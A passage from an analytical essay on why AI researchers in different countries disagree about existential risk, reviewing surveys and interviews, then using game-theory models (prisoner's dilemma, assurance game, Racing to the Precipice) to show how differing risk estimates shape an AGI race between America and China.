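Researchers in some countries may worry less because fewer of them have read the arguments for worrying. Severin Field, who also led the interviews with 25 researchers, tested part of this idea with a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He wrote to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had published at the NeurIPS conference, but he also wrote to doctoral students, personal contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. He defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a higher bar than usual.

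Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, was similarly unfamiliar to 58%.

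Respondents who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to worry less about AI. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that others overstate the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers.

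A few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. They know the terms because of their work, and many chose that work because they were worried. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average response to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Judging from the reported percentages and averages, the sample appears to have included only seven or eight safety researchers.

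Reading about the danger could make people worry, worry could lead them to read about it, or expecting AGI soon could lead them to do both. Field tested whether reading changes minds by having respondents rate nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three of the texts were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell about alignment. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance, and very different texts had similar effects.

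Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading is very different from years among colleagues who discuss the subject. The experiment was too small to show that exposure has no effect, but it does not support Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The 2023 survey has the same problem of cause and effect. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction a higher median probability, but Grace and colleagues point out that they may have thought about it because they were worried. They also report that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, but elsewhere they report a median answer of 5% for what appears to be the same group. If it is the same group, the two figures cannot both be right.

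Exposure can explain differences between countries only if researchers in some countries know less of this literature. Japan may fit, since it had few alignment researchers and little public discussion of AI's long-term risks. China fits less well. In Afra's interview *Topology of "China AI"* (2025), an engineer at a large Chinese technology company says that after ChatGPT came out he deleted Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and spent countless hours on LessWrong, an English-language forum where people debate AI safety. This is only one person's account, but it shows that people in China who read English can find the arguments. Researchers who know the arguments can also still disagree about the risk. Field contrasts LeCun, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, with the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%.

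### Companies and universities

If where researchers work explains the differences between countries, company and university researchers should disagree in every country, and countries should differ mainly because they have different proportions of each. Interviews by Field and colleagues support the prediction that the two groups disagree, at least in America. A professor told them that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen argument after argument against rapid progress turn out to be false.

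The gap could widen if companies keep models capable of AI research for their own use, as half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected. University researchers would then judge the technology by weaker models than the ones company staff use every day.

Larger surveys do not show the same divide. In 2023, researchers in industry and in universities both gave extinction a median probability of 5%, and they were almost equally hopeful. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the survey included only about 14 people from industry. "Industry" also covers people who improve delivery routes or advertising, so a handful of frontier companies could still have an unusual culture.

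In China the public pattern is almost the reverse. Andrew Yao, who works at a university, and Yi Zeng, who works at a state academy, warn about extinction, while company founders talk mostly about growth. Working on advanced AI therefore does not seem to make people speak openly about its dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic may be different because their founders were already worried about AI and attracted staff who shared that worry. DeepSeek's founder came from finance, and Alibaba was an online retailer long before it built language models.

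### Growth and everyday technology

Another explanation is based on everyday life. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a reprint of Vivian Wang's March 2026 report for *The New York Times*, examines why people in China are much more positive about AI than Americans. It cites a KPMG survey in which 69% of people in China and 35% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

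Part of Wang's answer is that people in China can see what AI does for them. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots help patients avoid hospital queues, and most of the leading models are free. The country has also changed very quickly. The writer Afra Wang describes a grandmother who once walked for five hours to buy a clock and now has an online shopping addiction. The Ideas Letter's *The People’s Republic of Techno-Optimists* makes a similar point, that AI feels normal to older people who went from ration coupons to livestreams.

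Qian doubts that this is simply optimism. She writes in the magazine Asterisk that more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in China's state sector by the end of 1999. Many people concluded that each new technology was the "last bus", and that anyone who missed it would be left behind for good. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses in AI, which could reflect enthusiasm or fear. The two are hard to distinguish in polls. In one, 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI, although 49% thought it would replace jobs.

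Comparing regions within China could test the two accounts. The layoffs were concentrated in the north-east, while the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. If good experiences of growth produce hope, people from the Delta should be more positive about AI than people from the north-east. If fear of being left behind explains the positive answers, north-easterners could be just as keen to use AI but more worried about losing their jobs to it. A poll would need to ask separately about hope, fear and the harm of being left out.

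Neither account has much support as an explanation of researchers' views. The students at Tsinghua and Peking universities fit both, since they grew up during the boom and 80% of them expected AI to do more good than harm. But most of the volunteers in Zeng's 2021 survey also lived in China and saw an existential risk in strong AI. American researchers use the same products as the rest of the American public but seem to be more hopeful.

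People who are hopeful about AI can also see dangers in it. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) reports a small survey of people in China and Germany who were not AI researchers. Every Chinese participant who rated the risk of criminals misusing AI chose the top of the scale. Such agreement probably means that very few people rated this risk, so the result is weak evidence of how common the worry is.

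### Science fiction, Confucius and Shinto

Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction had "deeply shaped" the people building AI in the West, who read it when they were young. He mentioned Iain M. Banks, whose novels describe a rich society run largely by benevolent machines. Schneider called the idea "sort of a hot take", and nobody seems to have tested it. One could test it by asking researchers what they read at fifteen and whether they expect AGI, but a correlation would not show that the books shaped their views, because people who already love the idea of intelligent machines may choose such books.

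Banks's novels might help explain why Americans want to build AGI, but they do little to explain why many Americans fear it. Stories also spread easily between countries. The Chinese engineer in Afra's interview loves the American television series *Westworld* and reveres *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, an American book about minds and machines. Yet he agreed with Afra that few people in China truly believed in AGI.

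His own explanation was that Chinese philosophy does not encourage the "technological faith" that belief in AGI requires. The only committed believer he could name was Liang Wenfeng. Others make broader versions of this argument, citing a practical, Confucian outlook in China or a Shinto belief in spirits in Japan.

These traditions are many centuries old, so they cannot easily explain a change that took a year. Soon after the interview, the heads of Alibaba and Zhipu were also talking about building superintelligence. Culture might slow the spread of an idea, but money and technical progress seem able to overcome that resistance quickly. A shared heritage also cannot explain why Yao wants superintelligence banned until it is safe while Huang Tiejun wants stronger defences.

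The Shinto argument has even less support. Studies found no special fondness for robots in Japan, and Yamakawa expects people to lose control of AI.

### What people can say and what others reward

If researchers hide their real views in public, they should sound more worried in anonymous surveys than in interviews under their own names, and the difference should be largest where speaking out is riskiest. People in China have reasons to be careful. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, according to The Star, and state media have compared people who worry about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. The engineer in Afra's interview says eminent Chinese scientists hold ranks equivalent to a minister's, so criticising them in public is unthinkable.

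Chinese authorities allow some discussion of AI catastrophe. Wasil and Durgin collected public Chinese warnings about AGI, and Xi Jinping has said that AI must not "spiral out of control". A scientist can therefore speak about human extinction in general terms. It may be much riskier to say that a particular Chinese company is being reckless, or that a government plan should stop.

Rewards probably matter more than bans. *Mandate of AI* (2026), an essay from Afra's newsletter, argues that the Chinese state largely decides what a technology company should do and think about. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify research on AGI by interpreting the government's "AI+" plan creatively. Others stress practical uses, as officials do. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, says that bringing AI to everyone is more important for China than the "grand narrative" of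 AGI. He may well believe this, but it is also the view the government favors.

Researchers elsewhere have incentives too. American academics can lose standing by taking an intelligence explosion seriously, while companies can attract investors by predicting one. An article by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts the Chinese government's description of AI as a national mission with a Western emphasis on risk, as in the EU's AI Act. This contrast is between governments rather than researchers, and it no longer describes America well, since President Trump talks mostly about winning the AI race.

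Incentives explain what people say better than what they believe, though incentives can also shape sincere beliefs. If a ministry pays for AI in factories, more researchers will spend their careers on that work, and they may come to see superintelligence as a distraction.

### Who moves abroad

Migration can make two countries look different even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a country trains 100 AI researchers, and half of them expect AGI within ten years. Half of these believers move to America, where the largest AI companies are, but only a tenth of the doubters do. The country keeps 25 believers and 45 doubters, so 36% of the researchers who stay expect AGI within ten years, compared with 83% of the 30 who leave.

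Enough researchers move between countries for this to matter. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about whether AI could come to have feelings. About 49% of the researchers came from Asia, but only 18% lived there.

Migration could also explain why two findings seem to conflict. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others did, but a professor from China told Field and colleagues that when he raised the idea of an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo, users did not think it was possible. The surveys may have reached many believers who had emigrated, while the professor was hearing from people who had stayed. The findings also concern different things, because someone can expect machines to do every job by 2040 without expecting an intelligence explosion.

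Nobody has shown that researchers who believe in AGI are more likely to emigrate. Many people move abroad to do a doctorate, earn more or join a spouse, and some believers return home. Tencent's chief AI scientist, for example, used to work at OpenAI. Living in America may also change what people think, but it had not removed the gap in the 2016 survey, which included many emigrants from Asia.

### Which explanations survive

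Workplace and incentives are the best-supported explanations, though both have limits. Working inside a frontier company helps explain why some Americans take an intelligence explosion so seriously, and incentives help explain why people in China and in universities say less about one. Migration is a plausible explanation and could have a large effect, but it is untested. Chips and robots probably affect which research gets money more than they affect what people believe. Researchers who know the safety literature tend to worry more, though it is unclear which causes which. Everyday experience mainly explains public opinion, and ancient philosophy is the weakest explanation.

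Existing data could test some of this. The 2024 international survey has enough respondents in China and the United States to detect a gap of roughly ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Dreksler and colleagues recorded where people came from and where they lived, so their data could show whether people who emigrated answer differently from those who stayed, at least about AI and feelings.

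A new survey could separate more of the explanations by recruiting people who took their first degree in China and now work at a Chinese company, a Chinese university, an American company or an American university. If workplace matters most, the two company groups should give similar answers. If schooling or culture matters most, all four groups should give similar answers and differ from Americans in the same jobs. The survey would need about 350 people in each group, or 1,400 in all, to reliably detect a difference between 30% and 40%.

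To allow for limits on speech, the survey could hide each person's answer. Half the respondents would see three harmless statements and say how many they agreed with, without saying which. The other half would see the same three statements plus a fourth, such as "China should slow its development of AGI". If the first half agreed with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.7, about 30% of respondents would support slowing down, though nobody could tell which ones. This method needs a larger sample than a direct question.

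A single survey would not show whether American companies make people believe in AGI or hire people who already do. The best way to find out is to survey doctoral students before they choose a job and again two years later. If those who join frontier companies were already more convinced than their classmates, the companies are attracting believers, but if they become more convinced only after they join, the work or their colleagues are changing their minds.

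The staff of Chinese AI companies would be the hardest people to reach, and even studies of specialists include few people from Asia. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risk from around the world. Of the 211 who gave a region, 17 were from Asia.

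## Models of a race between sides that judge the danger differently

The surveys do not show how dangerous AGI looks to the people who would decide whether to race for it. Simple models can still show which differences in perceived risk would change a race. To build one, researchers list each side's options, assign a value to every outcome, and work out what a side would choose if it cared only about those values.

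### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two sides each choose whether to race to build AGI or hold back. Coming first is worth 100 to a side, and coming second is worth 20. If both hold back, each gets 70. A side that races alone comes first, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. Whether one side races or both do, the race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both.

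A side that races against a cautious rival can expect 100 × (1 − p). If both race, each has an even chance of 100 or 20, which averages 60, so it can expect 60 × (1 − p). A side that holds back while the other races can expect 20 × (1 − p). Each side works these out using its own estimate of p:

| What happens | Value to a side | If it thinks p = 0.1 | If it thinks p = 0.4 | If it thinks p = 0.5 |
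|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| It races alone | 100 × (1 − p) | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Both race | 60 × (1 − p) | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Only the rival races | 20 × (1 − p) | 18 | 12 | 10 |

Holding back is the best reply to a cautious rival only if 70 is at least 100 × (1 − p), which means p must be at least 0.3. Racing is the better reply to a rival that races unless catastrophe is certain, because 60 × (1 − p) is otherwise more than 20 × (1 − p).

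Two unworried sides, each with p at 0.1, are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether the other side holds back (90 rather than 70) or races (54 rather than 18). Both therefore race and get 54, though both would prefer the 70 they would get if neither raced.

If one side puts the danger at 50% and the other at 10%, both still race. The less worried side races for the same reasons as before. The more worried side would hold back if its rival were cautious, but against a rival that races, it expects a payoff of 30 from racing and 10 from holding back, so it races too. Its fear makes the race look much worse to it but doesn't change its choice.

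Two worried sides are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do so, and to race if it does not. Writers on AI also call this a trust dilemma, a coordination game or a stag hunt. At p = 0.5, holding back earns a side 20 points more than racing if its rival also holds back (70 against 50), and 20 fewer if the rival races (10 against 30), so it should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. At p = 0.4, the gain is only 10 and the loss is 24, so it needs to be about 71% sure (24 ÷ 34). At p = 0.3, it would need to be certain. A modest fall in fear can therefore end a joint slowdown even while both sides still think a race is very dangerous.

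The 30% threshold depends on how bad a side thinks a catastrophe would be. Compared with joint caution, racing alone gains a side 30 points if it goes well and loses it 70 if it goes badly, and 30 ÷ (30 + 70) is 0.3. A side that valued catastrophe at −900 instead of 0 would lose 970 if racing went badly, so its threshold would be 3%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, makes the same calculation for someone who thinks doom would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. For that person, a 10% chance of doom is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

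### When a frightened side gives way

In the example, fear has no effect on a side whose rival is already racing, because the danger is the same whether or not that side joins in. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect". If a catastrophe would harm everyone and waiting does nothing to prevent it, the harm cancels out when a side compares racing with waiting. A small chance of controlling AGI is then better than none, and the paper concludes that the only rational strategy is to race.

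This conclusion assumes that a second racer adds no danger. That may be wrong, because two racers may cut more corners than one, and either project could go wrong. Suppose the worried side thinks that a lone race carries a 30% chance of catastrophe and a two-sided race 80%. If its rival races, holding back is now worth 0.7 × 20 = 14 and racing is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the worried side holds back. The unworried side, which still sees a 10% danger either way, then races alone and expects 90, its best possible result.

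The margin is small. If the worried side put the danger of a two-sided race at 75%, it would value racing at 15 and would race after all. With these values, it yields only if it thinks its chance of surviving a two-sided race is less than a third of its chance of surviving one in which only one side races.

The frightened state also yields only if second place is tolerable. If second place were worth 10 to it instead of 20, holding back would be worth 7 and racing 11. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that its model simplifies by treating defeat by a rival state as just as bad as a catastrophe, although states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. The paper notes that correcting this could make breaking an agreement somewhat more tempting, because losing the race would be less bad. Preferring conquest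 to destruction would also make a frightened state more willing to yield.

If both sides see the danger of a two-sided race in this way, and put the danger of one side racing alone at slightly under 30%, they are in a game of chicken. Each wants to race if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will race. Each side then gains by appearing unafraid, whatever it really thinks.

### Cutting corners to win

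A side can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and much of the later work draws on its model. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

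Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.2. Its rival is less capable, at 0.6, but takes fewer precautions, at 0.3. The rival wins with a score of 0.3, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. The value it puts on another team's success depends on enmity, which ranges from 0, where it doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own level, given what the others have chosen.

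The simplest case has two teams, full enmity, capabilities between 0 and 1, and no information about anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose both have a safety level of 0.5. A team that lowers its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, since half of its victories end in disaster, so it gains 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These cancel out, so neither team has reason to change its level, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

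The model has two other cases. Under private information, each team knows its own capability, and under public information, everyone knows everyone's. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Highest possible capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
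| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A wider range of capability makes the race safer, because the result then depends more on skill and teams gain less by skipping precautions. Lower enmity also makes it safer. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but not always. For example, with private information, an enmity of 0.5 and a highest capability of 5, the chance of disaster falls from about 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

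More information can increase the danger because teams can better judge when cutting corners is worth the risk. A team that knows nothing might already be ahead, so cutting corners could risk a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose. In the first row of the table, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.1 under private information. Under public information, the danger comes from close races. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of its rival also chooses a safety level of 0.1, even if both are very capable.

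Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams know exactly how much danger remains at any level of precaution, and so agree about it. The teams in their model therefore differ in capability but not in how worried they are. Suppose instead that in the first case, with two teams and no information, both think that skipping precautions is half as dangerous as it really is. The same method then gives a safety level of 0 for both, and the true chance of disaster rises from 50% to 100%. Underestimating the danger makes winning look more valuable and precautions less valuable, and both effects lead the teams to take fewer precautions.

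### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include luck in their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. A state that is 0.1 ahead has a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50.

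More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skipping a precaution raises a state's chance of winning by more. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. In the paper's main illustration, this happens above a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because many rivals discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less.

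Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The Americans could not check, so they hurried to catch up instead. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, when they themselves had 40. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000.

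The atomic bomb is a similar case. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, and Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. These cases fit the theory, but they are few and were chosen to illustrate it. In them, a country also misjudged its rival's capability. The Americans overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had, which is a different mistake from underestimating how much it feared war.

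*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state will use a new technology before it has learned to use it safely. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it may take the risk because it has no other chance of winning. Helping such a laggard catch up would make everyone safer. This complicates the American policy of staying ahead, since the race could be safest when the lead is either very long or gone.

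Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can be partly or wholly self-defeating, because rivals respond by taking more risks with it. A version of this happens in the worked example, where two sides that put the danger of a race at 35% could hold back if they trusted each other enough. If better safety research then cut the danger to 20%, racing would become the best choice for both. The chance of a catastrophe would rise from zero to 20%, even though a race had become safer. Borrowing American safety methods, as some Chinese companies plan to do, could have the same effect if the methods make the companies more confident without removing the danger.

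### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on whether fear can stop the race from being a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first, but if either country does it, both suffer harm.

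Suppose that being first is worth 100 and second 20, and that an accelerating country beats a careful one three times out of four. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's expected prize from 60 to 80. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the harm that acceleration does to each of them is less than 20, and in an assurance game if it is more.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, each country earns something from ordinary AI. Suppose that if AGI arrives, a country gains 10 points more by accelerating than by developing carefully, after subtracting the cost of accelerating. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, countries will keep developing carefully as long as this earns them about 1.1 points more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, it must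 earn them 10 points more. A country that expects AGI soon is therefore harder to restrain, so differences in when countries expect AGI could matter as much as differences in how much they fear it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reports that adding dangers that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

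Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks the same way. Dropping that assumption gives the same result as the worked example. If one country put the shared cost at 10 and the other at 30, the first would accelerate whatever the second did. The second would then bear that cost whatever it did, so it would accelerate too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a different result: a frightened country can make the world safer by holding back on its own. They study superintelligence rather than AGI. In their model, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing country wins and zero if a paused country wins. Since a paused country can still win, "pause" is perhaps better understood as slow and careful development.

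They measure the cost of losing control in units of a safe victory, and find four possible "worlds":

- **Preemption:** both countries race.
- **Trust:** both would pause if each trusted the other to.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause without needing any trust.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

When the countries are equally capable, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas put the countries in Preemption if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, and in Safe Harmony if it is worse than that.

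Subversion occurs when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries did the same thing, and 62% of the time if it paused while the laggard raced. The leader then gives up fairly little by being cautious, while the laggard has almost no chance unless it takes risks. If both think losing control would be about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, even though they fear catastrophe equally.

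Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs for future work, but their formulas can be applied to them. If two countries are equally capable, and one thinks losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good while the other thinks it is only equally bad, the first pauses whatever its rival does and the second races. In the worked example, by contrast, both sides race because neither can reduce the danger by holding back. What a worried country should do about an unworried rival therefore depends on how much danger its own racing would add, a factual question that cannot be settled with any of these models.

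Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, so it is unsurprising that they stress the conditions under which a ban would suit everybody. They also say the room for a ban is currently limited.

In the models so far, rivals choose a strategy and stick to it, or switch between a few. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely, or at least no less likely, as the company gets further ahead of safety research.

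In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies race if the danger is low. If it is high, an all-out race cannot last, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. If it is moderate, either racing or a safe joint pace can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes the joint pace easier to keep, because racing then gives a company less of an advantage over its rival.

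If one company is ahead when the joint pace begins, it waits for the other to catch up before they advance together. This is almost the reverse of Amodei's plan, in which America slows down only as far as it can without losing its lead over China. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries, but a government may think that letting a rival catch up means giving up its security, whereas a company would lose profits.

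Secrecy makes the joint pace harder to keep. Suppose a company can hide a new model for six months, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. A company that secretly races will be three months ahead before its rival can respond. If the danger is in the middle range, cheating becomes worthwhile when companies can hide their models for long enough. To remedy this, Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators see a company's models before it releases them.

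This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which information makes things worse. The teams in that model choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take fewer. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react to each other, and information lets each check that the other is keeping to the joint pace. Openness should therefore help most when there is an agreement to check, and could otherwise do harm.

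### The most optimistic actor decides

The least worried side can decide what happens to everyone even when the sides are not rivals. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for the world, any of whom could take an action that affects the rest. If each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is best.

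Suppose five laboratories could each release a technology that would do slightly more harm than good. They study it independently, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that at least one underestimates the harm and releases it.

*Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A laboratory could protect itself by treating its rivals' restraint as evidence and asking what they might have noticed. This works only if the laboratory knows that its rivals could have gone ahead and chose not to.

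The curse is weaker if the laboratories read the same research, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes, and five of them are little more likely to go wrong than one. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on GreaterWrong, a mirror of a rationalist forum, objects to how people use the idea, especially to discourage others from actions that might cause harm. A rule that nobody may act until all agree would also let the most pessimistic person block a useful medicine. This is a good argument about medicines, because society can usually withdraw a bad one, but it is much weaker for AGI if a single mistake could be permanent.

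Bostrom and colleagues leave selfish motives out of their model, so a race should be worse than the model predicts. In the model, a worried laboratory refrains from building AGI and hopes that the others do too. In the worked example, a worried side joins the race when it sees an unworried side racing. The unworried side's decision then makes everybody hurry, as well as ensuring that somebody will build AGI.

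### Who is playing, and for what prize

Most models of the race between America and China treat each country as one person with one estimate of the danger, p. But Yao in Beijing and many of Anthropic's staff in San Francisco might put p above 0.3, while Trump calls the danger a hoax. The relevant estimate is the one held by whoever can stop the race.

A country also has several companies, and it holds back only if all of them do. Suppose America has four leading companies, and each has a 90% chance of keeping to a slowdown, independently of the others. The chance that all four keep to it is 66%. That would be enough for a Chinese government that put the danger at 50%, which needs a chance of at least 50%, but not for one that put the danger at 40%, which needs at least 71%. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that companies follow national priorities. Roussel and colleagues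 acknowledge that rivalries inside a country can override its long-term interests, and give America's four-year presidential elections as an example.

How much the winner would gain is just as uncertain. Many arguments for racing assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. According to Matt Sheehan, whom Thompson interviewed, Bessent has said that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. Sheehan accepts that the prisoner's dilemma is real, but he doubts Bessent's claim and says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to support.

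If Sheehan is right, the case for racing is much weaker. Suppose leading alone were worth only 80 in the worked example, and coming second 50. Holding back would then be the best reply to a cautious rival at any danger above 12.5%, instead of 30%. At p = 0.5, a side would need to be only 20% sure of the other's restraint to hold back itself, instead of 50%.

A decisive military advantage could also be a reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumption that superintelligence would bring such an advantage, and argue that this is why a race would be so dangerous, because a country that expected to lose everything might start a war to prevent it. They conclude that if both countries put survival first, they face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

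*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States, without settling the question, to concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, whatever course it takes, by making its systems more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' military AI. If this worked, coming second would do less damage, so holding back would also be less risky.

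How the players behave, however, depends on the prize they believe in. An American official who expects a decisive advantage will act on that belief even if it is mistaken. These beliefs can also differ between countries. If China's leaders see AI mainly as a way to improve many industries, as Sheehan thinks they do, they might value second place much more highly than Bessent does.

Beliefs also change. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite the 2023 open letters, opinion polls, an executive order from President Biden and the Bletchley summit. Most of this evidence is from America and Britain. If fear rose in only one country, the result could be Subversion instead of a joint pause. Trump's remarks in September 2026 show that concern at the top of a government can also fall.

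Even an accident that frightened both sides equally might not stop a race. Suppose it raised both sides' estimates of the danger from 10% to 50%. They would move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, but each would have spent years watching its rival race. Unless each now thought the other was at least 50% likely to hold back, both would carry on.

### Misreading the other side's fear

Two sides can also end up in a race that neither wants because each thinks the other is probably unafraid. Suppose both put the danger at 50%, but each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other is worried. An unworried rival would certainly race, so each side can be at most 40% confident that the other will hold back, and it needs 50% confidence to hold back itself. Both therefore race, with an expected payoff of 30 each instead of the 70 they could have had if both had held back, and with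 what they both estimate is a 50% chance of catastrophe.

The mistake is hard to discover because each side sees the other racing and takes this as proof that it was right. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, describes a similar trap. Either of two companies can stop for good, but the other learns of this only after a delay. In one possible outcome, neither expects the other to stop, so neither does. Neither learns anything that would change its mind, and they race until there is a disaster.

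A race can start even when one side knows the other is afraid. Suppose China knows that America is worried, but thinks there is a 60% chance that America believes China is not worried. If America does believe that, it will race however worried it is. China therefore sees at most a 40% chance that America will hold back, so it races too.

Racing is also poor evidence that a side thinks AGI is safe. A side that puts the danger at 50% but values leading alone at 150 instead of 100 would race even against a cautious rival (75 against 70), and from outside it would look just like a side that saw no danger. The two call for different responses, because evidence of danger might persuade the side that thinks AGI is safe not to race, while the ambitious side may care more about what it would lose by coming second.

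People in both countries seem prone to these mistakes. Mahnken doubted that anyone in China was discussing AI's risks, and Chinese analysts interpreted American executives' fears as commercial calculation. These misreadings aren't evidence of what either government privately believes, but beliefs like these could start a race between two sides that both worry about AI's risks.

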